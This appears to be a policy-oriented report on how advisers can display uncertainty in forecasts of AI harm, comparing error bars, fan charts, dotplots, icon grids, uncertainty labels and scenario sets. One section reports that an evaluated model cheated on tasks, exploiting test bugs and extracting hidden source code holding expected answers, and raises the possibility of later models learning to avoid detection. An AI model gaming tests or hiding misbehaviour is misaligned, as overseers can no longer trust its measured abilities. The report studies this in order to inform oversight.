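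The display should also show how much the measure must cut the risk to be worth its cost. The cut must be at least 31% if the official uses the mean risk of 2.94%, or 91% if the official uses the median of 1%. If engineers are confident of a cut between 40% and 60%, more research on the measure's effectiveness won't change the decision under either average, so the official would do better to investigate why D and E are so worried.

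The same calculation gives a rough value for the biosecurity measures. Parry and colleagues' question paired 100,000 deaths with $1 trillion in damage, which matches the figure of about $10 million that US policymakers assign to a life. Cutting the yearly risk of a $1 trillion loss by 0.85 percentage points is worth $8.5 billion a year. The value would be higher if the typical qualifying epidemic did more than the minimum harm, and it applies only if AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. It is also based on median forecasts. A quarter of the forecasters put the yearly outbreak risk at 0.005% or less. At that risk, even a measure that eliminated it would be worth at most $50 million a year. For the quarter who put the risk at 1% or more, the same measure would be worth at least $10 billion a year.

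## Choosing how to draw the range

An adviser can show a minister a range as an error bar, a shaded band, a fan chart, a set of dots, a bundle of lines, an animation or a grid of icons. The choice depends first on whether the forecast is of an amount or of the probability of one event. The Forecasting Research Institute panel forecast $70 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 if AI progress is rapid. This is an amount, so a chart can show how likely each amount is. The biosecurity survey's fall from 1.25% to 0.4% is in the probability of one event, so a chart can show only the two probabilities and how much forecasters disagree about them. Most experiments on these displays used amounts, such as wind speeds, bus times and inflation rates. Most also tested members of the public, though one compared three range formats at the COP21 climate summit.

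Leaving the range out affects readers too. *Anchors aweigh?*, a Bank of England working paper by McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026), found that half of the members of the public who saw a single-line forecast of inflation thought it showed little uncertainty, when it gave no information about uncertainty. Joslyn and LeClerc asked people to play the manager of a road maintenance company, who could pay to salt the roads or risk a penalty if the roads iced over. People who saw an estimate of uncertainty beside the overnight temperature forecast made better decisions than people who saw only the temperature, salting more often when it was worth the cost and less often when it wasn't.

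### Error bars and shaded bands

An error bar is a line that extends from a marked central estimate to the two limits of the range. A shaded band joins the limits for successive dates and fills the space between them. According to a guide in Scientific American, intervals like these may be the most common way to show measured uncertainty. They take up little room, but everything between the two ends looks the same, so a reader can't tell whether values in the middle are more likely than values near the ends.

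McMahon and colleagues showed inflation forecasts in six formats to 300 members of the UK public and 75 experts, who included economics PhD students, central bank staff and financial journalists. Among the public, about 60% of those who saw a plain range knew that outcomes near the central forecast were more likely than outcomes far from it, compared with 68% of those who saw a fan chart and 54% of those who saw a single line. The plain range was not reliably better than the line.

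Joslyn and LeClerc found that people often mistook the two ends of an uncertainty range around a temperature forecast for the day's high and low. An official could similarly read a bar from 0.2% to 10% as the risk this year and in some later year. A label on the bar itself, such as "lowest and highest of five forecasts", would make that mistake less likely.

A bare range also lets readers favor the values that suit their views. Someone who dislikes regulation can assume the truth lies near the bottom of the bar, and someone who fears AI can place it near the top. In two studies, Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues found that people's motives and worldviews affected which values inside a range they thought likely. Skill with numbers did not explain the effect, but the effect shrank when the researchers made the correct reading clear. For a panel forecast, an analyst can make the correct reading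 clear by marking the individual answers on the bar.

Viewers can also misread a shaded band that widens over time. The cone on a hurricane map covers the likely path of the storm's centre, and it widens because the path is harder to predict further ahead. A viewer can easily think that the storm is growing, or that a town just outside the cone is safe. A band around the yearly risk of an AI disaster would also widen towards 2050, and an official might think the danger was growing even if the central line was flat.

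Even a correctly labelled bar may not show what the reader needs to know. Suppose 400 hospitals take an average of 10 days to recover from a cyberattack, while another 400 that have adopted a security measure take an average of 9. Recovery times in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 days. The 95% confidence intervals for the averages are 9.6 to 10.4 days and 8.6 to 9.4 days, so the two bars look clearly separate. A prediction interval, which shows where a single hospital's recovery time would probably fall, runs from about 2 to 18 days without the measure and about 1 to 17 days with it, so these bars overlap almost entirely. A hospital with the measure would recover faster than one without it only about 57% of the time.

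*From Delays to Densities* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, which found that people overestimated the size of an effect more when a chart showed uncertainty about an estimate than when it showed how much individual outcomes varied. Prediction intervals, which show the variation in outcomes, are therefore safer for an executive deciding about one hospital. But a health minister deciding for a thousand hospitals needs the average, because a measure that saves a day at each hospital saves a thousand days in total. The minister might wrongly dismiss the measure after seeing two prediction intervals that nearly coincide.

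### A 50% band or a 95% band

In places with high fire danger, electricity companies sometimes shut off the power when strong winds could blow trees into the lines. Researchers have used this decision to test charts. Participants see a forecast of wind speed for the next hour and decide whether to turn a circuit off before the wind passes 50 miles per hour. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) reports an earlier finding from this task that people chose more cautiously when they saw a 95% band than when they saw a 50% band.

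*Decisions in the Balance* (2026) reports four experiments on how people read wind forecasts. The first compared 15 kinds of chart and five kinds of text, all describing the same forecasts. Participants relied mainly on how wide the drawing looked and whether any part of it crossed the 50 mph line. They relied on the same cues in two further experiments, where they could choose their own charts or combine several. Professional grid operators were more cautious overall, but the cues influenced them too.

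More caution is an error only if it costs more than it saves, and in this task anyone can work out when it does. Fygenson and colleagues paid participants 5 cents for each choice that turned out to be right. Turning the circuit off always cost 2 cents, and leaving it on when the wind passed 50 mph cost 10 cents. If p is the probability that the wind passes 50 mph, the expected payments in cents are

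turning off: 5p − 2

leaving on: 5(1 − p) − 10p = 5 − 15p.

Turning off pays better when p is above 35%, so that is the decision threshold.

A 50% band leaves a quarter of the probability above it and a quarter below, so the wind has a 25% chance of exceeding the band's top edge. For a 95% band the chance is only 2.5%. Someone who turns the circuit off whenever the band crosses the line will therefore act at any risk above 25% with a 50% band and at any risk above 2.5% with a 95% band. Fygenson and colleagues used risks of 0%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. On those forecasts, someone following this rule would make the best choice every time with a 50% band, but with a 95% band would turn the circuit off needlessly at 5% and 25%.

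With a different penalty, the 95% band would be better. If readers act when a band touches a danger line, and acting is worthwhile once the chance of passing the line exceeds t, then the band should contain 1 − 2t of the probability. The band should therefore be 80% for a decision threshold of 10%, and 95% for a threshold of 2.5%. This rule is an inference from the arithmetic and that habit, and these experiments did not test it.

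In the cybercrime forecast, the top of the 50% band is $93 billion. Suppose a finance ministry should set up an emergency fund if there is at least a 10% chance that losses will exceed $120 billion. The ministry couldn't tell from the 50% band whether to act, because the band would look the same whether that chance was 1% or 20%. The top of an 80% band would reach $120 billion when the chance of exceeding it reached 10%. Since several ministries may use the same chart with different thresholds, it is safer still to print the probability of exceeding each threshold on the chart.

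None of this works for a range around the probability of a single event. A bar showing the five invented forecasters' expected cuts in risk would include the 0.91-point cut at which the $2 billion measure pays for itself, but it would not show how likely the measure is to be worthwhile.

### Fan charts and forecasts that miss

A fan chart continues a line of past values with a central forecast and nested bands, each covering a stated share of the probability. In McMahon and colleagues' version, a dark band covered 70% of outcomes and a paler one extended this to 90%. When the researchers asked how likely inflation was to be between two values, about half of the public and 80% of the experts answered correctly from the fan chart. With a plain range, about 17% of the public did, though the researchers considered one of the other answers understandable.

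Members of the public scored slightly higher on the researchers' combined accuracy measure with a dial like a car's speedometer than with the fan chart, but both they and the experts rated the dial the hardest format to understand. McMahon and colleagues' preference for fan charts therefore depends partly on how easy people find them, which matters if officials stop looking at charts they dislike.

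In the second part of the study, McMahon and colleagues tested what happens when a forecast turns out to be wrong. Participants forecast inflation for three years, then revised their forecasts as new information arrived in stages.

| Stage | What participants had just seen | Share within half a percentage point of the best forecast for the final year |
|---|---|---|
| A | Twelve years of inflation and the central bank's past forecasts | 65% |
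| B | The bank's forecast for the three years | 90% |
| C | Inflation in the first year, which missed the bank's forecast | 65% |
| D | The bank's revised forecast | 84% |

The paper's abstract lists 1,600 UK participants, but its description of the design lists 1,600 observations and says each person went through the stages twice, which would make about 800 people. Each participant saw the bank's forecast as a single line in one run and as a fan chart in the other, in random order. The researchers also randomized how far the forecast missed and in which direction.

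Before inflation missed the bank's forecast, the expectations of people who had seen a fan chart were 0.03 percentage points further from the bank's forecast than those of people who had seen a line. After a large upward miss that took inflation away from the bank's forecast for the final year, they were 0.25 points closer. They were 0.05 points closer across all misses that led away from the final-year forecast, and there was no clear difference across all misses combined. McMahon and colleagues call the fan chart an insurance policy for the bank's credibility. They describe the protection as lasting into the final stage, but by then the differences were no longer statistically significant.

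This protection could be useful to a body that publishes yearly forecasts of cybercrime losses, because some of those forecasts are sure to miss. It is irrelevant to a probability of catastrophe, because a single year can almost never show that probability to be wrong. People in the experiment were right to stay close to the bank's forecasts, which were the best possible ones for the model that generated the data. Forecasts of AI harm come with no such assurance. If a panel's method is flawed, officials ought to move away from its forecasts after a large miss, and a chart that keeps them close would make their decisions worse.

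The 90% fan chart also made people a little less overconfident at first. McMahon and colleagues asked participants for a range that would almost certainly include the true figure. Between 65% and 75% gave a range narrower than 1.25 percentage points, the width of the middle half of past inflation rates. Seeing a 90% fan initially widened people's ranges by about a tenth of that width, while a 70% fan had no clear effect. Both fans gave similar protection after a forecast missed.

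An adviser may want a wide fan to show how uncertain the forecast is and a narrower band for a particular decision. Nested bands can show both if the edge that matters for the decision has its own label.

The pale outer band of a fan chart needs care because, in a forecast of harm, it includes the worst outcomes. *Transparent Risks* (Matzen, Howell and colleagues, 2024) found that fewer people chose to evacuate when a map showed risk through transparency, whatever colour it used. Adding bold borders only partly corrected this. The experiments used maps, so the result may not hold for fan charts, but a firm outline around the outer band is easy to add and may help.

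### Dots, lines and animations

A quantile dotplot turns a distribution into a small number of equally likely outcomes. To draw one with 20 dots, an analyst cuts the distribution into 20 slices that each hold 5% of the probability, puts a dot at the middle of each slice, and stacks the dots that fall close together. A reader can estimate a probability by counting dots. In a dotplot of cybercrime losses in 2031, ten dots would lie above $70 billion, and five of those would lie above $93 billion.

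In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) paid people according to how well they decided when to catch a bus. People who saw 50-dot plots made choices with an expected payoff of 97% of the maximum, 5 percentage points more than people who were shown no uncertainty. Their choices were also more consistent, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, 4 points less than in the group shown no uncertainty. A curve showing the probability that the bus would arrive by each time worked nearly as well. Text did worse, and how well it worked depended on which probability it stated. This is better evidence for dotplots than a test of chart reading would be, because the study measured decisions against the best available choice.

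Officials may need a sentence of explanation before they can use a dotplot. In a small pilot by Stokes and colleagues, people unfamiliar with dotplots ranked them as fuzzier than a smooth curve of the same distribution. In a second pilot, which explained the dots, people ranked them as more concrete. The main experiments compared charts, text and speech, using forecasts of overnight temperature. Charts and text led to the most rational decisions, but people trusted speech most. An adviser who briefs a minister aloud should therefore also provide the forecast as a chart or in writing.

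Readers can also mistake a set of separate forecasts for a probability distribution when the forecasts are drawn as dots, and this is especially likely with AI forecasts. In McMahon and colleagues' dot plot, each of nine dots was one forecaster's most likely value for inflation, as in the US Federal Reserve's published projections. Such a chart can't show the probability that inflation will fall in a given range. When asked for this probability, nearly all the experts realised that they couldn't tell from the chart, but more than 75% of the public didn't say that they needed more information, and most picked a specific probability. Many people also thought that the chart showed little uncertainty. A chart of four AI models' forecasts looks just like a small quantile dotplot, so it needs a label such as "each dot is one model's forecast".

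Another option is a hypothetical outcome plot, an animation in which each frame shows one result drawn at random from the distribution. Viewers get a sense of how often each kind of result appears. *Evaluating judgment of spatial correlation in visual displays of scalar field distributions* (2025) describes both animations and quantile dotplots as helping people reason about probabilities as frequencies.

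For rare harms, though, an official would have to watch for too long. Suppose each frame shows a possible 2028, with or without an epidemic, and the official watches 50 frames at each risk level. At two frames a second, the 100 frames take 50 seconds. The chance of seeing no epidemic is 53% at a yearly risk of 1.25% and 82% at 0.4%. About 44% of officials would see no epidemic at either level and might reasonably conclude that the safety measures made no difference.

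An ensemble of lines shows several possible paths on one chart. The paths may come from different forecasters or from repeated runs of one model. The lines show details that a band hides, such as a path that rises sharply and then falls. But the viewer has to judge which outcomes are likely from how the lines cluster, and the lines are hard to tell apart when there are too many.

In *Effects of Forecast Order, Cost, and Risk on Decision Making*, Matzen, Stites and colleagues (2024) let 192 people build such a chart in the power shut-off task. Participants started with one line and could add up to 19 more. When extra lines were free, people typically looked at five or six, and the order of the lines did not affect their decisions. When each extra line cost one cent, many people guessed from the first line alone, and they made worse decisions if that line was the highest or lowest in the set.

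A busy official is probably more like the people who had to pay, so a briefing that reveals forecasts one by one should start near the middle. The same paper cites earlier work in which showing more lines increased trust and helped people predict trends, though going beyond six to nine lines added little.

Six lines are too few to represent a rare outcome. If an analyst picks them at random, a path with a one-in-twenty chance will be missing 74% of the time. If the analyst adds that path on purpose, it becomes one line in six and may look more than three times as likely as it is. Labeling the path with its probability would help, but a dotplot or a printed number shows the probability more simply.

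### Risks too small for an ordinary axis

The biosecurity survey's fall from 1.25% to 0.4% is barely visible on an axis that runs from 0 to 100%. This table compares how that fall looks on three axes, each 10 centimetres tall, and on a grid of icons.

| Display | Without the measures (1.25%) | With the measures (0.4%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axis from 0 to 100% | 1.25 mm above the bottom | 0.4 mm | 0.85 mm |
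| Axis from 0 to 2% | 62.5 mm | 20 mm | 42.5 mm |
| Logarithmic axis from 0.01% to 100% | 52 mm | 40 mm | 12 mm |
| Grid of 2,000 icons | 25 coloured icons | 8 coloured icons | 17 icons |

Shortening the axis to 2% makes the fall easy to see, but it also makes a risk of 1.25% look high, since its mark is almost two-thirds of the way up. Stokes and colleagues cite a finding by Kale, Kay and Hullman that when a chart emphasises averages, people overlook the uncertainty and judge the size of an effect by the distance between the marks. An analyst can greatly change that distance by choosing where the axis ends.

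On a logarithmic axis, each equal step multiplies the risk by the same amount, for example from 0.01% to 0.1% and then to 1%, so it suits forecasts that differ enormously. In Parry and colleagues' survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. On an ordinary axis, the lower figure would look like zero. A logarithmic axis starting at 0.001% would show both clearly.

But equal distances on a logarithmic axis mean equal ratios, so the chart shows the relative reduction. A fall from 62.5% to 20% would cover the same 12 millimetres as a fall from 1.25% to 0.4%, though it prevents fifty times as much expected harm. The falls that the five invented forecasters expect would all have the same length, which hides their fiftyfold disagreement about how much expected harm the measure would prevent. The axis also has no zero, so a forecast of 0% cannot be plotted. Dots are safer than bars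 here, because a bar's length would depend on where the analyst starts the axis.

Many people also misread logarithmic axes. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed US residents the same death figures on either a linear or a logarithmic axis. About 84% of those who saw the linear axis answered a basic question correctly, compared with 41% of those who saw the logarithmic one. The graphs showed growth over time, not small probabilities, so the gap may differ for AI risks. Labels such as "1 in 100" and "1 in 1,000" would at least make the steps explicit.

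Instead of using an axis, an analyst can draw two grids of 2,000 icons each. Each icon is one possible 2028, and the coloured ones are those with an epidemic. One grid has 25 coloured icons, for the risk without the measures, and the other has 8, for the risk with them. The coloured icons are grouped so that people can count them. Readers can see both that the risk is small and that the measures would remove about two-thirds of it, whereas neither kind of axis shows the absolute and the relative change together well.

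Icons can still distort a decision. In *Numerical and Visual Representations of Uncertainty Lead to Different Patterns*, Matzen, Howell and colleagues (2024) compared icon grids with the same frequencies written as numbers. They report that the visual cues in the grids can change how people perceive the risk. For instance, a reader might focus on the 25 coloured icons and ignore the other 1,975. Printing "25 in 2,000" and "8 in 2,000" under the grids lets readers check their impression against the numbers.

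A grid is also a poor way to show a range. The five invented forecasters' estimates would need separate grids with 4, 10, 20, 60 and 200 coloured icons, and five more grids to show the risk with the measure in place. A grid of 2,000 icons can't show a risk smaller than 0.05%, which is ten times the lower figure from Parry and colleagues' survey. For a rare AI harm, it is probably best to show the measure's effect on the central forecast with a pair of icon grids, and the individual forecasters' estimates with a separate row of dots on a logarithmic axis.

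### Matching the display to the task

Most of these experiments tested one kind of chart on one kind of decision. *Uncertainty Visualization* (Padilla, Kay and Hullman, 2020) describes reasoning with uncertainty as hard for both novices and experts. The last column lists who was tested, because results from the general public may not hold for officials.

| Reader's task | Display to use | Support for it | People tested |
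|---|---|---|---|
| Compare a rare risk with and without a measure | Two icon grids with the same total, and the numbers printed below | Weak: Carling and colleagues support frequencies in words, but icons can change how large a risk seems | General public (Carling and colleagues) |
| See how far forecasters disagree about a rare risk | One labelled dot per forecaster on a logarithmic axis | Mostly reasoning: many people misread both forecaster dots and logarithmic axes | General public; economics experts for the dots |
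| Check whether an amount will pass a threshold | Quantile dotplot, with the probability of passing the threshold printed beside it | Good for dotplots in bus decisions (Fernandes and colleagues) | Paid participants making bus decisions |
| Check a threshold when only a band is available | Band whose width suits the decision threshold | Good evidence that width affects choices (*Decisions in the Balance*); the rule for choosing the width is an inference | Mostly non-experts; one experiment with grid operators |
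| Follow a trend in a measurable harm | Fan chart with labelled bands | Good for inflation (McMahon and colleagues), including after some large misses | General public; economics experts for chart reading only |
| Compare a few possible paths | Six to nine lines, with one near the middle first | Moderate, from wind forecasts | General public |

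## Writing the uncertainty note

An adviser can add an uncertainty note, a few words or a symbol beside a forecast, to show how far to trust the forecast and what its range leaves out. For example, a forecast of a 25% chance of rain tomorrow deserves more trust than the same forecast for a day two years from now.

### What a range leaves out

A range includes only the doubts that an analyst has put into numbers, so it can leave out other reasons to distrust the forecast. The model may be wrong, for instance because it treats related errors as independent. It may omit a cause of harm, as a model of cybercrime does if it includes criminal gangs but not states. The evidence may be thin, or the forecasters may have done badly on similar questions. A model that omits a cause can even produce a narrower range than a better model, because it has fewer uncertain inputs.

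An analyst could widen the range to allow for these doubts. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021) describes how statisticians who combine clinical trials adjust the results to reflect expert opinions of the evidence. The paper adds that nobody had studied how readers interpret the adjusted figures, and that merging the two kinds of uncertainty makes a forecast less transparent. A wider range also doesn't show which doubt widened it, so an official can't tell whether a new study would help.

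Fygenson and colleagues cite research in which readers who were given no information about uncertainty made their own guesses, which can vary widely and conflict with the evidence. Leaving out the uncertainty therefore doesn't make readers treat a forecast as certain.

### The effect of a "low confidence" label

Fygenson and colleagues tested the simplest kind of note, a statement that the forecasters' confidence was low, medium or high. Across three experiments, just over 920 members of the public had to decide whether to cut the power before strong winds arrived. With the payments that produce the 35% decision threshold, cutting the power earns an average of (5p − 2) − (5 − 15p) = 20p − 7 cents more than leaving it on, where p is the probability that the wind exceeds 50 miles per hour.

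The same formula gives the average loss from a wrong choice. The last column of this table shows how a "low confidence" label changed the odds of cutting the power in the first experiment, compared with no label.

| Chance that the wind passes 50 mph | Better choice | Average cost of the wrong choice | Change in the odds of cutting the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Leave on | 7 cents | No clear change |
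| 5% | Leave on | 6 cents | No clear change |
| 25% | Leave on | 2 cents | Up 84% |
| 50% | Cut | 3 cents | Down 26% |
| 75% | Cut | 8 cents | Down 42% |
| 95% | Cut | 12 cents | No clear change |

If someone would cut the power half the time without the label, they would cut it about 65% of the time with the label when the risk was 25%, 43% when it was 50%, and 37% when it was 75%. The label made people more cautious just below the decision threshold and less cautious above it. A "high confidence" label changed little, except that it made people more willing to cut the power when the risk was 95%.

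The researchers matched the outcomes to the probabilities on the charts, so participants would have earned most by ignoring the label, but participants had good reason to think it meant something. A person who distrusts a forecast should move back towards what they believed before seeing it. For someone using the 35% threshold, this justifies cutting the power after a 25% forecast only if their earlier belief was above 35%, and leaving it on after a 75% forecast only if that belief was below 35%, so no single belief justifies both changes. The pattern could come from participants having different starting beliefs or, as Fygenson and colleagues interpret it, from participants becoming less sure what to do.

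If officials respond in the same way, a bare "low confidence" label on a forecast of AI harm will make them more likely to choose whichever option the figures count against, which isn't always the more careful one. Fygenson and colleagues recommend such labels to temper readers' decisions, but an official also needs to know whether the forecast is more likely to be too high or too low.

### Words, icons and colours

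In the second experiment, 314 people saw the confidence level either in words alone or with an icon that used blur, transparency or colour. In the third, the researchers put these signals on the forecast band itself and compared 312 people's choices with those of the words-only group. Blurring the band would have made it look wider, so the researchers instead drew a fog-like edge around it that darkened as confidence fell.

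Most designs affected choices much as words did, except the transparent icons and the dark edge. With these, the difference between low and high confidence influenced choices more at risks of 5% and 25%, and less at 50% and 75%. That finding comes from an exploratory analysis, and the planned test found no evidence that the design altered the overall pattern. "Medium confidence" didn't consistently produce different choices from "high confidence", so an adviser loses little by dropping it.

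For colour, the researchers used red for low confidence, yellow for medium and green for high. Participants found these colours a natural way to show uncertainty, but associated them with danger much more than they did words or the other icons. On a chart of AI harm, a tiny probability based on weak evidence would appear in red and a well-supported forecast of enormous losses in green, so an official could easily think the first was more serious.

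Colour didn't change decisions more than words did, so this confusion hasn't been shown to distort them, but it is still a risk to guard against. Fygenson and colleagues suggest using the colours to emphasise danger, which a confidence label shouldn't do. The dark edge had a similar fault, since people associated it with danger more than they did the blurred icons. Words are the safest default because participants rated them a more intuitive sign of uncertainty than blurred or transparent icons, and an adviser can add a reason to them.

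### An earlier study with a different result

Padilla and colleagues found that low-confidence labels made people more cautious overall. In their first experiment, 90 people played a Red Cross manager deciding each night whether to send blankets to alpaca farms in Peru. Blankets cost $1,000, and failing to send them cost $6,000 if the temperature fell below freezing, so sending them was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above 1,000 ÷ 6,000, or about 17%. Participants first judged 12 temperature forecasts, drawn as quantile dotplots, without a confidence label, then 36 labelled low, medium or high confidence.

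People took more risk than the payments justified when a forecast had no confidence label, and less than the payments justified when it was labelled "low confidence". They became more cautious as the stated confidence fell, but even "high confidence" made them more cautious than no label. Practice may explain part of that last difference, because the unlabelled forecasts always came first. It can't explain the differences between the three labels, which appeared in random order.

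The disagreement with the wind study may be partly statistical. Padilla and colleagues estimated the forecast temperature at which people switched from sending blankets to withholding them. Their analysis allowed for a label changing that temperature, but not for a label making people less decisive on both sides of it, so it could not have detected the pattern that Fygenson and colleagues found. The forecasts in the first alpaca experiment also never gave a chance of freezing above about 60%, while the largest fall in caution in the wind study came at 75%.

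People also responded differently to the label. In the first experiment, 46 of the 90 participants moved their switching point by less than 1°F between no label and "low confidence", and 17 moved it by more than 2°F. A second experiment with 90 people varied the spread of the dots as well as the label, and the spread had the larger effect on choices. Depending on the spread, 32% to 41% of people took more risk with "low confidence" than with no label. So an adviser can't assume two officials will respond to the same label in the same way.

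### What notes do to trust

Vague caveats can reduce trust, as van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues found in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). They ran four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one, some participants read that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others read the same figure with either a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a caveat that the estimate was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

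Across the four experiments, the caveat lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for the range. Trust in the source fell by 0.21 standard deviations with the caveat and hardly changed with the range. In one experiment, replacing "somewhat" with "slightly" or "a lot" made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. Readers seem to have noticed the caveat without paying much attention to what it said.

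People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted UK migration figures less to begin with, but ranges and caveats affected their responses much as they affected other people's. In an experiment on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers each saw one of three versions of a story about unemployment. Those who saw a range after the 3.9% rate ("between 3.7% and 4.1%") thought the figure less certain than readers of the plain version did, but didn't trust it or the statisticians measurably less.

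A later paper, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, reports two studies in which unquantified caveats again lowered trust in the information more than ranges did. Trust in the source fell in only one of the studies. The paper advises communicators not to replace a known range with a general statement that the figure is uncertain.

All of this work concerned statistics about measurable things. Notes on AI forecasts deal mostly with the quality of the evidence, which van der Bles and colleagues left to future research. The alpaca experiments suggest how readers might respond to such notes. People rated "low confidence" forecasts as less trustworthy, while the spread of the dots barely affected their ratings. Readers should trust weak forecasts less, but a standard caveat under every chart can't help them distinguish weak forecasts from strong ones,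 and may reduce their trust in both.

### A measurement that needs a note

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published three estimates of the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running.

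The estimates differ because the model often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of setup.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
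|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given; the estimate is beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. A chart showing 11.3 hours with a bar from 5 to 40 would follow METR's standard method but still mislead, because the bar leaves out the choice of scoring rule, which can multiply the estimate by more than 20. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. An official comparing models on that figure alone might rank this one too low. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several informative long tasks, and the top of the resulting interval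 is more than five years of full-time work.

The note should include what METR still felt able to conclude, because an official who read only "not robust" could wrongly assume that METR had learned nothing. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. The official should also know that METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

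The time horizon measures capability, not harm, so a model with a horizon of 270 hours isn't 24 times as likely to cause a disaster as one with a horizon of 11.3 hours. To estimate the probability of harm, a forecaster would also have to consider who will use the model and for what, how it will behave, and which safeguards will work. Even a drop in misbehaviour can need explaining. METR says it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

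A short note for a minister, dated June 2026, could read: "This estimate covers only software tasks and measures capability, not harm. It is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considers neither figure robust."

### A template

A note on a forecast of harm should give a date and explain what the range covers, what it omits and what would change the forecast. The experiments tested short labels and general caveats, not notes that give specific reasons, so this template is an inference from them.

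Parry and colleagues' survey, with its median probability of 0.3% for a human-caused outbreak in 2028, provides a forecast to try it on.

| Part | Useful note | Bad note | What is wrong with the bad note |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the range covers | "The middle half of 77 forecasters' answers. A quarter gave 0.005% or less, and a quarter gave 1% or more." | "Expert range: 0.005–1%." | Readers may think that all the answers were inside the range, or that it is a confidence interval. |
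| What it omits | "Any error the forecasters share. Their median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would complete a set of laboratory tasks, but only 5% did." | "All forecasts are uncertain. The true risk could be higher or lower." | This is true of almost any forecast, and similar caveats lowered trust in experiments. |
| What would change it | "New trials. The median fell to 0.2% after this one. It would be 0.7% if a trial showed AI raising novices' success from 5% to 25%." | "Confidence: LOW", in red | It gives no reason or direction, and red can suggest that the risk is high. |
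| Date | "Forecasts from August 2025 or later. The trial used AI models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help novices more." | "Updated regularly." | Readers can't tell which models or trials the forecasters knew about. |

The title above the forecast should be "Risk of a human-caused outbreak", not "AI risk", because the question includes outbreaks in which AI plays no part. A useful note also gives reasons why the forecast could be too high or too low. The forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices, which suggests that the 0.3% is too high, but newer models could make it too low. An official can ask a biologist about either reason, which is hard to do when the note reads only "low confidence".

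The adviser has to update the range and the median together. Parry and colleagues report that the forecasts moved notably closer together after the forecasters saw the trial results and one another's forecasts, so the old range shouldn't appear beside the new median of 0.2%. The adviser should also mention that the forecasters saw one another's forecasts, because people can move towards the group without learning anything new about the danger.

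How much of the note an official needs depends on the decision. Suppose a measure would halve the risk of a $1 trillion loss. If it costs $20 million a year, it pays for itself at any yearly risk above 0.004%. At least three-quarters of the forecasters originally gave a higher figure, so one line about the doubts is probably enough. If the measure costs $1 billion a year, it pays for itself only above 0.2%, which is the revised median, and any of the doubts in the note could change the decision.

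## Building scenario sets and scenario controls

An adviser can write in an uncertainty note that a forecast depends on how fast AI progresses or whether a law passes, but the official has to imagine the alternatives. A scenario set describes these alternatives in writing, and scenario controls, such as switches, sliders and menus, let the official explore them. Governments already use scenario sets for AI, while the best-studied scenario controls come from climate policy.

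### Written futures for 2030

In February 2026, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). It describes four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. If progress stalls, AI systems in 2030 can quickly do tasks that take people hours, but they are unreliable and need a lot of help. If it slows, they can handle well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. If it continues at its recent pace, they can also do many professional computer tasks that take people a month. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people at cognitive work.

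Hobbs and colleagues built four scenarios from published research, extrapolated trends and interviews with nine specialists in computer science or robotics, and the OECD's expert group on AI futures then reviewed them. Each scenario has scores from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, such as language, creativity and physical manipulation, and there are eight variants, such as "Digital-Only AI". None of the scenarios has a probability. The interviewees' own expectations for 2030 fitted the two middle scenarios, in which progress slows or continues, though they all thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible. An official who reads only the four headings will not learn which scenarios the interviewees expected.

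The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes the four scenarios and uses them to argue that governments need contingency plans for several futures. It gives each scenario a possible cause and a historical parallel. The parallel for stalled progress is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off. The parallel for accelerating progress is DNA sequencing between 2000 and 2020. The parallels make the scenarios easier to remember, but since every scenario has one, they don't help readers judge which is more likely.

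The five scenarios in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) differ in more than the speed of progress. They combine six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and cooperation between countries. The office used this method for its earlier set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), where it took two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, giving 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the 2026 set, the office separated job losses from adoption and rewrote all the scenarios with newer evidence.

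Scoring security separately from capability distinguishes "Slow Burn" from "Open Frontier", which both have the lowest capability score, 1 out of 5. Security scores 4 in Slow Burn, where cyber defences generally keep pace with attacks. It scores 2 in Open Frontier, where models that anyone can download become nearly as good as private ones and attackers generally outpace defenders. An official who had seen only the OECD's scenarios might assume that slow progress is safe.

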